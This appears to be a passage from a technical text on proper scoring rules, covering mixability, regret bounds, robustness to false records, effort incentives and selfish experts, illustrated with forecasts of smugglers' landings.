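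You can read η off the weight function. Plot each forecast as a point whose two coordinates are its losses if the event happens and if it doesn't. As the forecast runs from 0 to 1, the points trace a curve. Cabrera Pacheco and Williamson (2023), in *The Geometry of Mixability*, start from an observation of Vovk's that a strictly proper yes/no rule is mixable when its curve bends at least some fixed fraction as sharply as the logarithmic rule's does at every forecast. The sharpness of the bend at c is inversely proportional to w(c), so the best η is the smallest value of

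(logarithmic weight at c)/(the rule's weight at c) = 1/(c(1 − c)·w(c))

For the Brier rule w is 2, so the ratio is smallest at c = 0.5, where it equals 2. That gives the same bound as defensive forecasting, ln(N)/2, or 1.15 for ten experts. A threshold rule puts all its weight on one point, so the ratio there is zero and the rule isn't mixable. This fits the fair-coin season, in which the regret against the better of two experts, "always act" and "never act", grew like √T. The boosting rule isn't mixable either. Its ratio is 2√(c(1 − c)), which falls to zero as c approaches 0 or 1 because the rule puts so much weight there.

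Doubling a rule's losses halves η and doubles the bound, so comparisons make sense only between rules on a similar scale.

Fast learning makes the service more vulnerable to false entries. If the service starts with equal trust in A and B and updates by the logarithmic rule, A's weight after 100 nights is 99.4% on the true record and 24% with one false entry. Under the Brier rule with η = 2, A's weight is 62% on the true record and 57% with the false entry. The false entry has much less effect under the Brier rule, but the rule also barely separates the two forecasters in 100 nights.

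### What a small gap in loss proves

Suppose a forecaster's expected loss is within 0.01 of the lowest attainable. How far from the truth can the forecast be? Since the divergence d is the integral of |p − c|·w(c) between p and q, a weight of at least m everywhere makes it at least m(p − q)²/2, and so

|p − q| ≤ √(2d/m)

The smallest weight is 2 for the Brier rule and 4 for the logarithmic rule. A gap of 0.01 therefore puts the forecast within 0.10 of the truth under the Brier rule and within 0.071 under the logarithmic rule.

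Bao and Takatsu prove a version of this bound for any number of outcomes and show that such a bound exists exactly when the rule is strictly proper. They also settle a conjecture by showing that, for a broad class of strictly proper rules, the guaranteed distance can't shrink faster than the square root of the gap. Halving that distance therefore requires cutting the gap to a quarter, and choosing another rule in the class can improve only the constant. A corner in the Bayes risk doesn't improve the rate, because the gap grows faster with distance only at the corner itself, while the bound must hold for every forecast.

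A strictly proper rule can do much worse than the square root. The rule with w(c) = c, built earlier for users with high thresholds, has a weight that vanishes at 0, so a forecaster who forecasts 0 for an event with probability 0.084 has a gap of only 0.0001. Under the Brier rule, a gap that small would put her forecast within 0.01 of the true probability.

The distance between forecast and truth limits how much any threshold user can lose by acting on the forecast. It also limits ranking mistakes. If the forecasts for two events are each within 0.01 of the truth, they can put the events in the wrong order only when the true probabilities differ by at most 0.02.

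When an opponent picks the outcomes, there may be no true probability p for the forecast to be close to. The bound then applies to the calibration part of the score, with p replaced by the frequency of landings on the nights with a given forecast. If the calibration part averages 0.01 under the logarithmic rule, the average distance between forecasts and frequencies is at most 0.071.

The next table collects the figures for yes/no rules.

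| Rule | Most that one false entry can shift the gap between two forecasters | η | Regret bound for ten experts | Largest error with a loss gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong | 2 | none | no constant | 0.505 |
| Spherical | 2 | 1.41 | 1.63 | 0.132 |
| Brier | 2 | 2 | 1.15 | 0.100 |
| Clipped logarithmic | 9.19 | 1 | 2.30 | 0.071 |
| Logarithmic | no limit | 1 | 2.30 | 0.071 |
| Boosting | no limit | none | no constant | 0.071 |

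### The case for the logarithmic rule

The number η also bounds a rule's divergence. If a rule's weight is never more than 1/η times the logarithmic weight, its divergence is never more than 1/η times the logarithmic divergence. So a forecaster whose extra loss under the logarithmic rule is 0.02 has an extra loss of at most 0.01 under the Brier rule and 0.014 under the spherical rule. In general, a forecaster who does well under the logarithmic rule does well under every mixable rule, up to a constant factor.

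A small extra Brier loss doesn't guarantee a small extra logarithmic loss. If the true probability is 0.01 and the forecast is 0.0001, the extra expected Brier loss is only 0.0001, but the extra expected logarithmic loss is 0.036, about 370 times as much. Someone insuring against rare disasters may care a great deal about that difference. Cabrera Pacheco and Williamson report that Vovk called a loss *fundamental* under a condition that turns out to mean that its extra expected loss is always at least a fixed fraction of the logarithmic one. The Brier and spherical rules fail this test, because the ratio of the extra logarithmic loss to theirs grows without limit near 0 and 1.

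This makes the logarithmic rule the most demanding of the mixable rules, but not of all rules. The boosting rule gives every threshold at least as much weight as the logarithmic rule does, so a small gap under the boosting rule implies a small gap under the logarithmic rule. An evaluator who chose the boosting rule would give up constant regret.

The main drawback of the logarithmic rule is its unlimited weight, which let one false entry reverse the ranking of A and B. It also lets an opponent who reads an extreme forecast do more damage. If the service posts a probability of 0.001 that he will sail, he can sail and cause a loss of 6.9, compared with about 1 under the Brier rule. Clipping removes most of this vulnerability and keeps η at 1, so a clipped logarithmic rule is probably the best compromise for a service that wants severity but doesn't fully trust its records. The service should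 set the clipping limits near the rate of errors it expects in the record. If it cares mainly about decisions at ordinary thresholds, the Brier rule is safer, and a good Brier calibration score still protects every user with bounded stakes.

### Rewarding effort

A proper rule rewards a forecaster for reporting what she believes, even if she hasn't investigated. Her reward for investigating is the resulting increase in her expected score. Chen and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, assume that the person paying knows only a set of possibilities for what the forecaster might learn, and look for the rule that makes the smallest reward across that set as large as possible. They require the expected payment to an honest forecaster to lie between 0 and 1, since otherwise the reward could always be increased by scaling up the payments.

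The payer sometimes knows exactly what an inquiry could reveal. Suppose a forecaster believes 0.2, and an inquiry will move her to 0.5 with probability 1/3 or to 0.05 with probability 2/3. The best rule is then V-shaped, with its corner at 0.2. Under this rule, the inquiry raises her expected payment by 0.625, compared with 0.18 under the quadratic (Brier) rule and 0.20 under the logarithmic rule, both scaled to the same limits.

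The V-shaped rule has two serious drawbacks. First, at another cove, where an inquiry would move her belief from 0.4 to either 0.3 or 0.5, she expects no extra payment for inquiring, because both beliefs are on the same side of the corner. Second, the rule limits only her expected payment, so if a smuggler decides whether the boat lands, he can make her owe 4 by landing it after she reports 0.05. Chen and Yu mention that Hartline and colleagues limit the actual payments instead, which excludes the logarithmic rule.

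If the payer knows only that each piece of news will be small, the forecaster's expected payment rises by about half the variance of the change in her belief, times the weight w at her present belief. The worst case is therefore a belief where w is smallest. When expected payments must lie between 0 and 1, the minimum of w is at most 8 for any smooth rule, and only the quadratic rule attains 8. Chen and Yu prove that the quadratic rule is the unique best smooth rule in this setting for any number of outcomes.

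They get a different answer when the forecaster learns by watching repeated trials, such as flips of a biased coin. After n flips, one more changes her estimate by an amount with variance about p(1 − p)/n², so she learns least when p is near 0 or 1. A rule that rewards a flip equally at every p needs a weight proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), which is the weight of the logarithmic rule. They prove that the logarithmic rule is best among smooth rules.

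*Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2021) studies an expert who chooses how many coin flips to buy, at c each, before she is paid for predicting one future flip. The coin's probability p of landing heads is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The rules are scaled so that an expert who knew p would earn 1 on average and a report of 0.5 would earn nothing. When c is small, she stops after about √(p(1 − p)·w(p)/(2c)) flips, where w(p) is the second derivative of the expected payment for an honest report. If a flip costs 0.0001, she buys about 161 under the logarithmic rule whatever the value of p. Under the quadratic rule, she buys about 173 for a fair coin but only 75 for a coin that lands heads 5% of the time.

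Her average error is proportional to c^(1/4) times an index that depends only on the rule, so halving the error requires flips to be 16 times cheaper. The index is 0.296 for the spherical rule, 0.279 for the quadratic, 0.260 for the logarithmic, 0.255 for boosting and 0.253 for the best possible rule. The logarithmic rule's error is only about 3% above the minimum, and the quadratic rule's is about 10% above. The order changes if large errors matter more. Of these four familiar rules, the logarithmic rule does best when the payer minimizes the average fourth power of the error, and the quadratic rule does best when the payer minimizes the average sixteenth power.

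These figures are averages over coins, whereas Chen and Yu's are worst cases. Neyman and colleagues consider only yes/no events. Both papers also assume that the forecaster expects outcomes to follow her beliefs. If a smuggler read her forecast before sailing, she would no longer be rewarded for finding out his plans.

### Experts who want influence

Experts may also misreport because the service's method gives more weight to those who did well. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, study experts who report whatever maximises their expected weight in the next round, while an adversary fixes the outcomes in advance. They give the example of pollsters, whose ratings the website FiveThirtyEight published. Those ratings were based mainly on absolute loss at that time, and a firm with a low rating could lose business.

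A standard method multiplies each expert's weight by 1 − η·loss, with η below one half. Under the Brier rule, an expert maximises her expected weight by reporting her true belief. Under absolute loss, she does so by reporting 0 or 1, whichever is closer to her belief. For example, if one expert believes 0.49 and the other believes 1, they report 0 and 1. With equal weights, the reports tie, although the two beliefs together clearly favour the event.

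In general, an expert reports honestly exactly when the factor that multiplies her weight is a strictly proper score. The service can therefore update the weights with one rule while trying to minimize a different loss. Suppose it wants to minimize absolute loss and must choose yes or no each night. Updating by the spherical rule then keeps its total loss to about 3.41 times the best expert's in the long run. The standard method cannot guarantee a factor below 4 with selfish experts, while a factor of 2 is possible with honest ones. If the service may randomize, a method based on the Brier rule achieves a factor of 2.62, whereas with honest experts the factor approaches 1. Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that, under mild conditions, no method for selfish experts and absolute loss can guarantee that the regret per round approaches zero.

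The aggregating algorithm has a similar problem even with a strictly proper rule. Under the logarithmic rule, it multiplies an expert's weight by the improper linear score, so an expert who believes the probability is 0.6 maximizes her expected weight by reporting 1. Under the Brier rule with η = 2, she does so by reporting about 0.87. If she instead maximizes the expected logarithm of her weight, she still reports 0.6. A service that suspects its experts want influence can use the Brier rule with the standard method, which keeps them honest but guarantees regret only of order √T instead of constant regret.
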